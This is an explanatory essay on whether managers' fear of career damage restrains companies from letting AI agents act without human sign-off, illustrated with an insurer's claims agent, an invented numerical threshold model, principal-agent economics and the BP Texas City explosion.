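# Personal career risk as an informal brake on deploying autonomous AI

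## Who decides to let an AI system act alone, and who answers for it

Career risk is the chance that someone will lose a job, a promotion, a licence or their reputation because of a decision they made. In companies that use AI, it particularly affects the decision whether to let a system act without a person's sign-off. Somebody has to approve that, and if they fear the consequences, they may refuse, delay or ask for more tests. This reluctance is an informal brake on deployment because it comes from people's private incentives and not from a rule or a designated control.

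For example, a claims manager at an insurer might already use an AI agent, a program that can take actions such as looking up a policy or issuing a payment, as well as produce text. The agent checks each household claim against the policy and proposes to pay or refuse, and a human handler approves the proposal. The technology department now asks the manager to sign off on removing the handler's approval. Customers with a burst pipe would get their money in minutes, and the company would need fewer handlers. But some of the agent's decisions will be wrong, and they would go straight to customers under a change the manager had signed.

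Some insurers already automate many of their claims. Lemonade, an American company that sells its policies through chatbots, had automated roughly 55% of its claims by the end of 2025, according to its *Form 10-K*, the annual filing with the securities regulator. Its claims bot passes any claim it has no authority to settle to human experts. In German pet insurance, one large insurer processed 49.7% of its claims fully automatically in the same year, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*.

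Most of the industry is well behind them. The European Union's insurance supervisor, EIOPA (2026), surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds used generative AI, mostly at the proof-of-concept stage. Those insurers reported 957 uses, of which only 84 involved agents, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026). So most claims managers have not yet been asked to let an AI system act alone.

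### Five levels and two boundaries

Engineers have graded automation for decades. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment. A shorter scale works better for a question about sign-off. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) adapted a five-level scale from the human-factors researchers Endsley and Kiris for a survey of software developers. The levels are ordered by who decides and who acts.

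| Level | Division of work | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. None | The person decides and acts | A handler settles the claim without AI |
| 2. Decision support | AI suggests; the person decides and acts | The agent flags a doubtful invoice; the handler does the rest |
| 3. Consensual | AI may act, but nothing takes effect until the person signs off | The agent prepares the payment; the handler releases it |
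| 4. Monitored | AI decides and acts by default; the person keeps an optional veto | The agent pays or refuses; a handler can step in |
| 5. Full automation | AI decides and acts with minimal human involvement | The agent pays or refuses, and no handler follows the single claim |

Two steps on this scale matter more than the others. The action boundary is between levels 2 and 3, where AI goes from only advising to producing the work or carrying out the action. The decision-making boundary is between levels 3 and 4, where human sign-off becomes optional. "Autonomous AI" here means a system at level 4 or 5. The claims manager's agent is at level 3, and the technology department wants to move it to level 4.

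Crossing the decision-making boundary from level 3 to level 4 changes how errors reach customers. At level 3, a bad refusal reaches the customer only if the agent makes a mistake and the handler misses it. That check protects customers less if the handler has started approving files without reading them. At level 4, the agent's mistake reaches the customer unless someone happens to step in.

Making sign-off optional also changes whose name is on an error. A developer at Microsoft told Choudhuri and colleagues that marking approval "puts my name on it", and a handler who releases payments does the same with each claim. Once sign-off is optional, individual claims no longer carry a handler's name. The remaining name is that of the approver, the person who signed off on letting an AI system act on its own.

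Real systems seldom operate at one level for every case. In Australia, Allianz uses a team of agents for claims on food that spoiled during power cuts and storms, nearly all of them for AUD 500 or less. When Allianz first described the project, in *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, a human made the final payout decision, which is level 3. Its March 2026 account mentions only that Allianz sends potential rejections to experienced handlers. If payments now go out unreviewed, the same system is at level 4 or 5 when it pays and at level 3 when it refuses. An approver therefore usually chooses which claims the system can decide alone, by amount, type and outcome, and a nervous approver can limit it to very few.

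Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one do a simple task alone. The paper defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role, from operator to observer. One of those roles is also called "approver", meaning a user who clears particular risky actions while the system runs. The approver whose career is at stake acts earlier, when the company decides how much of this approval the system needs.

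### The people around the decision

Companies call the claims manager the agent's "business owner", meaning the person whose department benefits from it and pays for it. The manager can show lower costs and faster settlement if the agent works, but also receives the complaints if it fails.

The others have different stakes. The technology department gets credit for a live system, and when something breaks it can often say that it built what the business asked for. Legal and risk staff get little credit when a deployment goes well, but if they overlook a danger, they have failed at their job. The board wants the savings but also answers to shareholders and regulators, and it usually sees the project as one page in a long set of papers. The vendor that supplies the model earns money from its use and could lose a client if it fails, or more, depending on the contract. Vendors seldom play a minor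 role. Insurers, for example, told EIOPA that they rely heavily on outside providers.

The policyholder has no say in this decision. He or she gains from a quick payment and loses from a wrongful refusal, and some of that loss may never reach the insurer, for instance when a customer gives up and pays for the repair. This is third-party harm, meaning loss that falls on people outside the company and that the company does not pay for unless the law makes it. The insurer bears the cost when the agent pays too much, but the customer bears it when the agent pays too little. In its annual filing, Lemonade lists what could go wrong if its algorithms malfunction: policies it should not have written, bad prices and overpaid claims. It names wrongful denial separately, as a danger to its own business. That emphasis is not improper in a document for investors, but it is a fair indication of which errors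 a company notices without prompting.

British financial firms assign responsibility for AI quite clearly on paper. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 84% of firms reported an accountable person for their AI framework, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024). Most of those firms also reported three or more accountable persons or bodies, which rather weakens the first figure, because people who share a decision can each blame the others.

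Elsewhere there may be no approver. A third of enterprises have no individual role that is accountable for AI, according to a 2025 Wharton study cited in ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability*. *‘Intelligence may be scalable, but accountability is not’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a later report by Wharton and the consultancy Accenture, which found agents spreading through companies "often ahead of formal strategy and governance" and urged firms to assign decision rights before agents go live. Accenture sells help with this, so it has a commercial interest in the advice. Still, career risk is a weaker brake in companies without an approver, because nobody there has much reason to fear being blamed for approving a deployment.

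### Responsibility, accountability, blame and liability

People use these four words interchangeably, which leads to mistakes in the argument over career risk. Suppose the insurer's agent goes to level 4, and after a storm it refuses several hundred valid claims because a vendor update made it misread the dates on photographs.

Responsibility depends on who had the task and whose conduct contributed to the result. Here the vendor, the technology department and the claims manager all bear some responsibility, because the vendor shipped a faulty update, the department installed it without a proper test, and the manager had removed the check that might have caught it.

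Accountability is a relationship between people. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor, who must explain and justify his or her conduct and may face consequences, and a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. Inside the insurer, the forum might be the risk committee. The actor is the claims manager, who has to appear before it even if the vendor was mostly at fault.

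Blame is a judgement about who deserves censure, and colleagues, customers or newspapers can reach it without a committee. It can fall on someone with little responsibility and no formal duty to explain, such as the handler who was on shift that weekend. Career risk depends on blame at least as much as on the other three, because future employers hear the story rather than the committee's findings.

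Liability is the legal obligation to pay compensation or suffer a sanction. Company liability falls on the firm itself, whether or not any individual was at fault. Personal liability means legal sanctions on an individual manager, officer or director. A policyholder whose claim is refused would ordinarily pursue the insurer, not the claims manager, so the manager can lose a career over a failure without owing any money.

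Responsibility is unsettled even between firms. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed financial firms, AI vendors and regulators about who should answer primarily for harm from AI. Among regulators, 38% chose the regulated financial institution, compared with 18% of firms and 16% of vendors. Firms and vendors leaned towards a case-by-case approach (35% and 39%), in which responsibility depends on the circumstances and usually on the contract. Another 22% of firms and 24% of vendors, but only 9% of regulators, preferred shared liability, where each party answers only for its own part of the harm, or joint liability, where any one party can be made to answer for all of it. An insurer that has to compensate its customers may still recover money from the vendor through the contract or product liability law. A claims manager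 who expects to recover that money has one less reason to hesitate about letting an AI system act alone.

### Controls on paper and brakes in people's heads

A formal control is a restraint that the company or the law sets up on purpose, such as an approval rule or an audit. Allianz, for example, registers every AI use case early and assesses its risks at each stage from design to decommissioning. In Australia, its managers have dashboards that compare the AI's outputs with actual claim outcomes. Controls like these apply to whoever holds the post, and an auditor can check whether staff follow them.

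The informal brake operates when the claims manager leaves the request unanswered until next quarter, asks for one more pilot, or agrees to automate only claims too small for a failure to embarrass anyone. Nobody designed this restraint, it costs the company nothing to set up, and it ends when the manager leaves. It is also hard to observe. The insurers in EIOPA's survey named data privacy and security, regulatory compliance and a shortage of skilled staff as their main hurdles. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance report describes central-bank workshops whose participants said banks were cautious about agents in high-stakes work partly because some supervisors had not yet issued detailed guidance. These may well be the true reasons, but companies gave those answers rather than individual managers, and a manager who stalls to protect his or her career has good reason to call it compliance.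 General surveys are therefore weak evidence either way about how much caution comes from career risk.

The two sorts of restraint also reinforce each other. An approval rule requires someone to sign for the deployment, and that person may then fear being blamed if it goes wrong. If a company abolished the form, much of the hesitation might disappear too.

### Acting for someone else

In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party acts on behalf of another but has interests of its own. Here the principal is the shareholders, and the agent is the claims manager, not the AI system. The shareholders want the manager to weigh savings against errors as they would, but they cannot observe how the manager does it. The manager also knows things that the board does not, perhaps that the pilot ran during a mild winter with hardly any storm claims. One failed claims system matters little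 to a shareholder with fifty companies in a portfolio, but it could damage the manager's career. The manager may therefore refuse a deployment that the owners would want, or may approve one that they would not if the bonus comes this year and the failures come after the next promotion.

The same problem exists between the public and the insurer. The public relies on the insurer to treat claimants properly, cannot see inside its systems, and bears some losses that the insurer does not. So a manager who is too timid for the shareholders might be about as careful as the public would wish. The whole case for career risk as a safeguard depends on that possibility, which in turn depends on whether the manager's fear matches the danger to others. If it does, the manager hesitates most where a wrong decision would hurt policyholders most. If the fear depends on something else, such as the likelihood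 of a newspaper story, the manager may hold back harmless projects and approve harmful ones.

Defenders of the brake argue that an approver who would suffer personally from a visible failure will refuse risks that the company would happily take with other people's money. Critics answer that the approver fears blame rather than harm, and so will block useful systems and approve dangerous ones when those decisions are easier to justify afterwards. Other critics accept that the fear does some good but expect competition to overwhelm it once refusing AI becomes the greater danger to a career. Some people who want a firmer check would have the law name an individual who answers for the system, while others would make the company pay for the harm and let it decide how careful to be.

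## The case that career risk restrains risky deployment

Defenders of the informal brake argue that the person who approves a deployment has personal reasons to be cautious. Suppose a claims manager lets an AI agent pay and refuse claims alone. If the agent fails, people will notice, and the manager's name is on the approval form, whereas most of the benefit from success would go to others. Because the manager has only one career to lose, there is good reason to demand more tests, a staged rollout or human review of the riskiest decisions, even where no rule requires them. This extra caution also protects customers when they would bear much of the damage.

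### The position of the person who signs

The argument assumes that failures are visible, which is fairly safe to assume for large failures. If several hundred households had claims refused after the same storm, they would complain, and some would talk to a newspaper. Kathleen Peters, an innovation executive at the credit bureau Experian, predicted on a panel that agents would go rogue and that the results would make headlines (Gerut, 2025, *The race to deploy an AI workforce faces one important trust gap*).

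It is less certain that anyone could trace a failure to the person who approved the system. On the same panel, Chandhu Nair, who leads AI at the retailer Lowe's, said of finding out who is responsible for an agent's mistake, "It's hard to trace that back." Lowe's had many agents and no proper way to map them. The premise therefore fits a company where one manager signs off on one system, as at the insurer, much better than a company that keeps adding agents without keeping a list of them.

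A successful deployment mostly benefits shareholders, policyholders and the technology department, while the manager who approved it may get a slightly larger bonus. Refusing carries little risk for the manager by comparison, because a customer who waits nine days for a payment does not know that an agent could have made it in minutes. Managers therefore face a blame asymmetry, in which they lose more from a visible failure than they gain from an equal success and rarely take any blame for the benefits lost by refusing.

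Armour and Gordon (2014) point out in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* that diversified shareholders, who own a little of many companies, want each company to take more risks than a sole owner would. Managers, by contrast, have their human capital, the skills and reputation that earn their future wages, in one firm. VoxEU's *Bank governance and regulation* describes the same split in banking, where managers whose skills are specific to their bank tend to favour less risk than its shareholders do.

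People who answer for AI systems ask for extra checks. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports practitioners' worries about AI agents. One practitioner insisted on "a human validation" before an agent changes settings on machinery. Others feared agents that had no clear human owner to switch them off, especially agents with permission to change records or systems, because some of the harm they could do is irreversible. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 16 people who knew medicine, law, journalism or the public sector. The consequences for the decision-maker, such as legal or professional liability, were one of four factors that shaped whether professionals consulted AI tools. One interviewee said an algorithm's mistake is harder to explain than a person's, because everyone knows the usual justifications for human mistakes.

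Those interviews are better evidence of the motive than of its effect on deployment. The professionals Yu and colleagues studied were deciding whether to consult AI, which is a smaller step than letting it act alone. Someone who is worried may also still approve a deployment. Deployment figures are at least consistent with an effect. In 2025 Dev Rishi of Rubrik met executives from 180 companies and, according to Gerut, found about half still experimenting with agents, 13% scaling them up and none at the stage Rishi called autonomous AI. Rishi named security and governance as the main obstacle. But Rubrik sells security, the figures are a year old, and some companies may have had prototypes that did not work.

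### Career concerns in economics

In 1980 the economist Eugene Fama argued that companies often need no special contracts to keep managers honest, because managers care about their reputation in the job market. Holmström (1999) modeled this idea formally in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, first written in 1982, and found it only partly right. Employers do not know how talented a manager is, so they infer it from results and set future wages accordingly. This makes managers work hard, as Fama thought, but it distorts their choice of projects, because they care about what an investment's result will show about their talent, while the company cares about the money.

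An example with made-up percentages shows how the test works. Suppose employers think a manager has a 50% chance of being talented. A talented manager's projects succeed 90% of the time, and an untalented manager's 70%. After a success, employers should raise their estimate to about 56%, and after a failure they should cut it to 25%. The fall is four times the rise because employers expected a success and learn little from one.

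Success is also four times as likely as failure here, so the average estimate stays at 50%. A manager who is indifferent to risk would not mind the test, but a risk-averse one would rather not invest at all, because the test is a gamble that brings no gain on average. In Holmström's model, that manager can tell superiors that no worthwhile project turned up, and they cannot prove otherwise.

In Holmström's second example, managers show the same caution even though they are not risk-averse. The manager privately knows how promising a project is, while employers see only whether the manager invested and how the project turned out. Employers judge a failure against the average project that managers approve, so a manager whose barely promising project failed would look worse than he or she deserved. Managers therefore turn such projects down. Employers then expect better odds from the remaining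 projects, which makes a failure look even worse, and managers reject more projects until nobody invests in anything.

That result depends on employers being unable to check what the manager knew. The claims manager may therefore have another reason to want a long pilot. If the board has seen the results, the manager can show later that the odds were good.

Holmström and Ricart i Costa (1986), in *Managerial Incentives and Capital Management*, asked what a company could do about managers who reject projects that its shareholders would accept. In their model, the best wage contract works like an option on the manager's reputation, raising pay if the reputation rises and insuring the manager against a fall. This insurance makes the manager want to invest too much, so the company often has to ration capital. Under the best rule in their 1984 draft, the company accepts fewer investments than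 the cost of capital alone would justify.

In *Agency Costs and Innovation* (1988), Holmström similarly concluded that a company that tolerates more failure in research projects has to monitor the work itself more closely. An insurer that promised its managers they would never suffer for a failed AI system might therefore find them too keen to approve AI systems. It would then need formal limits to replace the restraint that fear had provided.

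There is also evidence that real managers play safe at their shareholders' expense. Gormley and Matsa (2016), in *Playing it safe?*, studied companies after an antitakeover law had given their managers more protection. The managers reduced share-price volatility and the risk of financial distress in ways that destroyed value. For example, they bought other companies to diversify, and investors marked the shares down when they heard. These deals were concentrated in firms whose managers had the most to gain from lower risk. The study shows that this caution occurs in practice as well as in theoretical models, though making an acquisition is very different from signing off on a claims agent.

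Career concerns can also encourage risk-taking, as Holmström recognised. A manager who feels undervalued may take a risk to prove their worth. *Career Concerns and Excessive Risk Taking* gives a similar example of a doctor who might choose surgery over a safer drug to show confidence in their own skill. An ambitious claims manager might approve the agent for the same reason.

### The worked model

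Whether an approver's caution helps the public depends on how it compares with the caution the public would want. The simple model of the claims agent below uses invented figures. In this model, a "failure" means thousands of wrongly refused claims.

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| V | Gain to the firm from deploying, whether or not the system later fails | $2 million |
| L | Loss to the firm if the system fails | $20 million |
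| H | Third-party harm if the system fails | $40 million |
| b | Approver's share of V, through bonus and promotion | 1% |
| q | Chance that the company dismisses the approver after a failure | 0.8 |
| D | Personal cost of dismissal to the approver | $600,000 |

Each party has a failure threshold, the highest probability p of system failure at which it would still choose to deploy. The model assumes that each party compares average gains with average losses and is not risk-averse.

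The firm gains V for certain and loses L with probability p. Deployment has a positive expected value as long as V is greater than pL, so the firm's threshold for p is V/L, which is 2/20, or 10%.

Society gains the same V but must also count the harm to outsiders, so its threshold is V/(L + H) = 2/60, or 3.3%.

The approver gets bV, or $20,000, whether or not the deployment fails. A failure leads to dismissal with probability q, and dismissal costs the approver D, so a failure costs the approver qD on average, or $480,000. The approver's threshold is bV/(qD), or 20,000/480,000, which is 4.2%.

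Four versions of the claims agent, identical except for their chance of failure, show what follows.

| Chance of failure | Expected result for the firm | For the approver | For society | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +$1.6 million | +$10,400 | +$0.8 million | Approves |
| 3.8% | +$1.24 million | +$1,760 | −$0.28 million | Approves |
| 6% | +$0.8 million | −$8,800 | −$1.6 million | Blocks |
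| 12% | −$0.4 million | −$37,600 | −$5.2 million | Blocks |

Career risk can stop a deployment that is profitable for the insurer but bad for society. The agent with a 6% chance of failure would make money for the insurer and lose twice as much for society, but the manager blocks it to avoid a personal loss of $8,800. The same happens to every project with a failure risk between 4.2% and 10%, even if the manager doesn't care about policyholders. Projects with a risk between 3.3% and 4.2% are also bad for society, but the manager still approves them.

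An approver who receives 1% of the gain but expects to lose $480,000 from a failure will choose as if a failure cost the firm $48 million, since $480,000 is 1% of that. The firm would actually lose $20 million, and the total loss would be $60 million. The approver is therefore much more cautious than the firm and a little less cautious than society would want.

The $48 million also determines how much testing the approver will demand. Cutting the chance of failure by one percentage point saves the firm $200,000 on average, and saves the firm and outsiders together $600,000. The approver would spend up to $480,000 of the firm's money on that reduction, because only 1% of the bill comes out of the approver's own reward. If a longer pilot costs $400,000 and removes one percentage point of risk, the firm would do better to skip it, but the approver would insist on it, and society would be $200,000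 better off.

These results depend on the approver having a stake separate from the organisation's. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) also includes reputational risk in a model of when to give a task to AI, but treats it as a cost to the organisation, which then picks whichever worker, human or AI, is cheapest after allowing for risk. If the approver's career were left out, the insurer would deploy at any risk up to 10%.

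### Why too much caution can help

Corporate governance usually treats managers' excess caution as a defect. The standard remedy is to tie their pay to the share price so that they take the risks diversified shareholders want. Armour and Gordon accept this remedy where contracts, liability and regulation make the firm pay for the harm it does, because managers who look after shareholders must then take that harm into account. Where the firm does not pay for the harm, the remedy leads managers to cause more of it.

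The model gives the same result. If the insurer replaces the threat of dismissal with a 1% share of all gains and losses, a failure costs the manager $200,000. The threshold rises to 10%, so the manager approves the agent with a 6% chance of failure. This aligns the manager's incentives with the shareholders' but leaves society $1.6 million worse off on average.

Banks provide the best evidence for this argument. Armour and Gordon cite several studies of the 2008 financial crisis which found that the banks whose executives had the strongest incentives to raise the share price took the greatest risks and suffered the greatest losses. Becht, Bolton and Roell (2026) explain why with an example in *Bank Governance*. A bank has assets of $30 and owes its creditors $30. It spends $10 on a project with a 10% chance of returning $80 and a 90% chance of returning nothing. Shareholders gain $7 on average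 and creditors lose $9, so a manager who serves the shareholders goes ahead with the project even though it destroys value. Becht and colleagues conclude that deferred share awards and shareholder votes on pay increased risk-taking after the crisis. They point to Credit Suisse, which had both and collapsed in 2023.

An insurer's claims department differs from a bank, however, because banks borrow far more than most companies and governments often rescue them. A bank already inclined to take risks may also choose share-based pay, in which case the pay is partly a result of that inclination. Armour and Gordon limit their firm conclusions to financial companies whose failure would damage the whole economy, and say that elsewhere the costs and benefits need careful scrutiny. They mention faulty software as a possible exception, because it can cause purely financial losses, which tort law (the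 law of civil wrongs outside contract) generally does not compensate. The insurer's policyholders are better placed because they can sue under their contracts, though many will not.

Even where the offset works, it works by coincidence, because nobody at the insurer set the manager's bonus and chance of dismissal with policyholders in mind. The brake improves on the firm's own judgement when the approver acts as if a failure would cost between $20 million and $60 million, but nothing keeps a real approver in that range.

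### Changes that reverse the result

The result is most sensitive to H, the harm that outsiders bear. If H is zero, society's threshold is 10%, the same as the firm's. The approver's threshold is still 4.2%, so every project they block with a risk between 4.2% and 10% would have been worth having. The approver is more cautious than society would want whenever H is below $28 million, the point at which the two thresholds are equal.

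The baseline also favours the brake by leaving out any gain to policyholders, such as faster payment after a burst pipe. If policyholders gained a total of $500,000 from the agent, society's threshold would rise to 4.2%, the same as the manager's. If they gained more, the manager would block some projects that are good for the public. A claims agent that saves thousands of families a week's wait could easily provide more than $500,000 in benefits.

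A bigger reward for the approver quickly weakens the brake. If the approver's share is 2.4% instead of 1%, their threshold reaches 10% and the brake is gone. Companies can weaken it deliberately with stock options, which pay out if the share price rises and cost the holder nothing if it falls. Kellogg Insight's *How Risk Aversion Motivates Executives* mentions research in which options reduced excess caution at firms that had just learned their workers were exposed to a carcinogen. However, Carline, Pryshchepa and Wang call the effect theoretically ambiguous in *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe*.

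Rewards can also distort how a manager spends time. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2018), describes employees who have some tasks that are easy to measure and others that are hard to measure. If a company pays them for the measurable tasks, they neglect the others. He thinks this probably contributed to BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, because the company pushed its exploration arm for measurable results at the expense of safety. At the insurer, the finance department can count claims settled per hour by the end of the week, but a wrongful refusal may not come to light for a year, if ever.

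The penalty matters as much as the reward. If the company dismissed approvers after only one failure in three, their threshold would again be 10%. The baseline also keeps D at $600,000 however much harm a failure does. It assumes that refusing costs the manager only the lost $20,000, so any added penalty for refusing would raise the threshold. New liability rules could change several of these figures at once.

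### When caution amounts to oversight

Oversight means refusing dangerous systems and approving safe ones, so a manager who refused every AI system would not be exercising it, even though this would also block the agent with a 6% chance of failure. Career risk can produce oversight only if the approver has the power to refuse, knows enough about the system to judge whether it is dangerous, and faces a penalty that depends on whether it fails.

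Holmström wrote in *Agency Costs and Innovation* that "responsibility and authority must be in a balanced relationship". He was discussing how much freedom to give employees whose results are hard to measure, but the point also applies to approvers. If a manager will take the blame for a system but cannot refuse it, fear of blame cannot restrain its deployment. The claims manager formally has the power to refuse, because the technology department needs the manager's signature.

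The manager can also let the agent pay claims on its own while leaving refusals to human handlers, which would protect policyholders and still bring some of the savings. But if the chief executive has already promised investors those savings, the manager's power to refuse deployment may have little effect.

A cautious manager who cannot tell safer agents from riskier ones will treat them all the same. Suppose half of the agents on the market have a 2% chance of failure and half have an 8% chance. The average risk is 5%, above the manager's threshold, so the manager refuses them all, and society loses $0.8 million for every 2% agent turned away. If the risks were 1% and 5%, the average would be 3%, below the threshold. The manager would then approve them all, including the 5% agents, each of which costs society $1 million on average.

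The claims manager understands better than most people what a wrongful refusal does to a family and which months bring the difficult claims, but knows much less about how the vendor's model works and when an update might change it. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) describes software engineers in a similar position. They remained accountable for AI-generated work while finding it harder to understand or justify how the AI had produced it, and one spoke of "not being able to fully vouch for the result". This kind of anxiety is useful if it makes the manager demand a comparison of the model's decisions with human handlers' decisions after every update. If it only makes the manager say no, the public loses the benefits of safe systems.

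The last condition is that a failure must make dismissal more likely. Suppose the manager already has a 30% chance of losing the job in a reorganisation. If a failure raises that risk to 80%, only the 50-percentage-point increase can influence the decision, so the manager's threshold rises from 4.2% to 6.7%. Delay has a similar effect. If half of all failures come to light only after the manager has moved on, q falls to 0.4 and the threshold rises to 8.3%, which is most of the way to the firm's own threshold. Holmström notes in his Nobel lecture that when valuable information arrives late, pay should depend on it. The insurer could do this by holding back part of the manager's bonus until the agent has been through a full storm season.

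At the insurer, a failure after a big storm would probably meet this condition if it came within a year or two of the approval. Wrongful refusals that accumulate slowly probably would not, since each one looks like an ordinary dispute. A failure that starts with a vendor's update is harder to judge. Holmström's 1999 paper predicts that managers will prefer projects whose failure they can blame on outside causes. A claims manager might therefore choose a well-known vendor because its name would make a good excuse, even if a smaller vendor's agent had done better in the pilot.

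## The case that it protects careers and not the public

Critics of the informal brake argue that approvers fear for their careers, and that this fear matches the danger to the public only for certain kinds of failure. In the worked model the match was fairly close, with a failure threshold of 4.2% for the claims manager and 3.3% for society. But that model had one sudden failure of a fixed size, which everyone noticed and most people blamed on the manager.

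### A penalty with a ceiling

An employer can dismiss a manager only once, so in the model dismissal costs the manager $600,000 however much damage the failure does. Suppose the agent could cause a total loss of $600 million instead of $60 million, for instance by refusing most claims after a flood that had made thousands of families homeless. Society's threshold would fall to 2/600, or 0.33%, but the manager's would stay at 4.2% because the manager's personal gains and losses would be the same.

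| Total loss if the system fails | Society's threshold | Approver's threshold | Society's expected result at a 3% chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | 3.3% | 4.2% | +$0.2 million |
| $600 million | 0.33% | 4.2% | −$16 million |
| $6 billion | 0.033% | 4.2% | −$178 million |

In every row the manager expects to come out $5,600 ahead by approving. The brake is therefore weakest for catastrophes.

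If the company's own loss also rose tenfold, to $200 million, its threshold would drop to 1%, making it more cautious than the manager. Harsher punishment by the employer would do little to change this. Even certain dismissal would lower the manager's threshold only to 3.3%. To lower it to 0.33%, a failure would have to cost the manager $6 million on average, ten times the cost of losing the job.

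A capped penalty can also affect which risks people choose. Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, argue that someone whose own loss is bounded has a reason to prefer arrangements that rarely fail but cause enormous losses for other people when they do. The claims manager might have to choose between an agent with a 4% chance of a $60 million failure and one that runs every claim through a single model, with a 2% chance of a $600 million failure. On average, the manager would gain $800 from the first and $10,400 from the second, while society would lose $0.4 million from the first and $10 million from the second. An honest manager could still choose the second, because failing half as often seems like a good reason.

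Taleb and Sandis do count a damaged reputation as a form of exposure, and they think exposure works partly as a filter, as when bad drivers crash and leave the road. Dismissal could remove reckless approvers in the same way, but very slowly when failures are rare. A manager who approves one agent a year, each with a 3% chance of failure, has a 74% chance of a clean record after a decade. A more careful manager who accepts only a 1% risk has a 90% chance. Their employer would struggle to tell them apart, and the first failure to reveal the difference could be the $600 million one.

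The best reply is that real penalties do grow with the damage. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation*, followed all 2,206 people whom American enforcement actions between 1978 and 2006 identified as responsible for misreporting. Of these, 93% lost their jobs, and the chance of job loss rose with the cost to shareholders. About 28% faced criminal charges.

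I doubt this rescues the argument.

In the model, the chance of dismissal can rise only from 80% to 100%. Karpoff and colleagues linked the chance of dismissal to shareholders' losses, but the losses from a catastrophe can fall mostly on outsiders. The criminal penalties came from the law, not from employers, and were for misreporting, whereas the claims manager would have made an honest misjudgement.

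Defenders also reply that the same tests may catch both kinds of failure. A manager who insists on a long pilot to avoid a $60 million failure may find the cause of a $600 million one. This argument holds if small and large failures have the same causes, but in the oil industry they often did not.

### Harms that nobody sees in time

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. According to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), BP's managers had measured and rewarded personal safety (avoiding falls and other everyday injuries) but given much less attention to process safety (preventing fires, explosions and leaks). Injury rates at the refinery fell while its equipment got worse. Executives considered intervening further but decided against it because the injury figures looked good. They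 also raised the site's bonuses after three people died there in 2004.

Contract workers at BP's Texas City refinery had just returned from a lunch celebrating their injury record when the refinery exploded in 2005, according to EHS Today's *CSB Critical Lessons from 2005 BP Texas City Refinery Explosion Ignored*. Five years later, on the day the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig blew up, officials were praising its crew for having few injuries.

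Fear also kept information from the people who needed it. Eight days before the Texas City explosion, the refinery's safety plan warned of a likely death within 12 to 18 months. It also listed as a key risk that the site was not reporting all incidents "in fear of consequences". In more than three-quarters of start-ups over the previous five years, liquid in the tower that later overflowed had risen above the range of its gauge, and operators had not reported it. Fear of blame gives an approver in that position a strong motive to avoid disaster, but it also leaves them with poor information about how close disaster is.

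A claims department could easily go wrong in a similar way to Texas City, although nobody there was deciding how much to leave to AI. If the agent wrongly refuses a few claims every day from customers who tend not to appeal, the manager may never hear about it, even if the harm reaches $40 million after some years. By then the manager may have moved on, or a claims handler with little control over the system may have taken the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish would call that handler a moral crumple zone.

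Suppose the manager has only a one in ten chance of losing the job over a slow failure like this. The manager's threshold is then 20,000/60,000, or 33%, which is more than three times the company's threshold and ten times society's. Taleb and Sandis make an exception for this situation. They do not expect reputation to restrain officials when the harm comes late and nobody can trace it to them.

But companies can make slow harms easier to see. After Texas City, the CSB recommended that the oil industry develop indicators of catastrophic risk, and the industry published a standard for them in 2010, according to the CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*. BP began to track leaks, fires and overdue inspections. The insurer could likewise have experienced handlers re-examine a random sample of refusals every month, and report the error rate to the board.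 The manager would then have a reason to worry about wrongly refused customers who never complain.

This is a good answer, but it is also a large concession, because the sample of refusals is a formal control that somebody has to set up before career risk can do anything about slow harms. The oil industry set up such a control after 15 people had died.

### Choices that are easy to defend

A frightened manager may look for the decision that is easiest to justify afterwards instead of the safest one. In a defensive decision like this, the manager thinks another option is better for the organisation but chooses the one that offers more protection from blame. The best-known example is doctors ordering needless scans for fear of a lawsuit.

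Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, asked managers in a large German public administration how common defensive decisions were. The invitation went down through six levels of hierarchy, and 950 managers took part. Each counted how many of their ten most important decisions of the past year had a defensive component, and the average was 2.5. About 80% of the managers reported at least one, and 17% said that at least half of their decisions were defensive. Managers reported more defensive decisions in teams that reacted to errors by looking for someone to blame.

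Defensive decisions may be even more common in private companies. The Max Planck Society's *Play it safe!* (2019) reported preliminary findings to that effect but gave no figures.

Artinger and colleagues begin with managers who hire consultants after making a decision, so that someone else can take the blame. The claims manager could do this too. Suppose a consultant's report costs the insurer $100,000, finds nothing new and makes the agent no safer, but reduces the manager's chance of dismissal after a failure from 80% to 50%. The manager's threshold rises from 4.2% to 6.3%. The manager now approves the agent with a 6% chance of failure, which they would previously have rejected because of the risk to their career, and society loses $1.7 million on average.

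Defensive decisions can also keep AI from people who would benefit from it. If policyholders' gains from quick payment, which the baseline left out, were worth $3 million in total, society's threshold would be 5/60, or 8.3%. The 6% agent would then be worth $1.4 million to society on average, but the manager would still refuse it.

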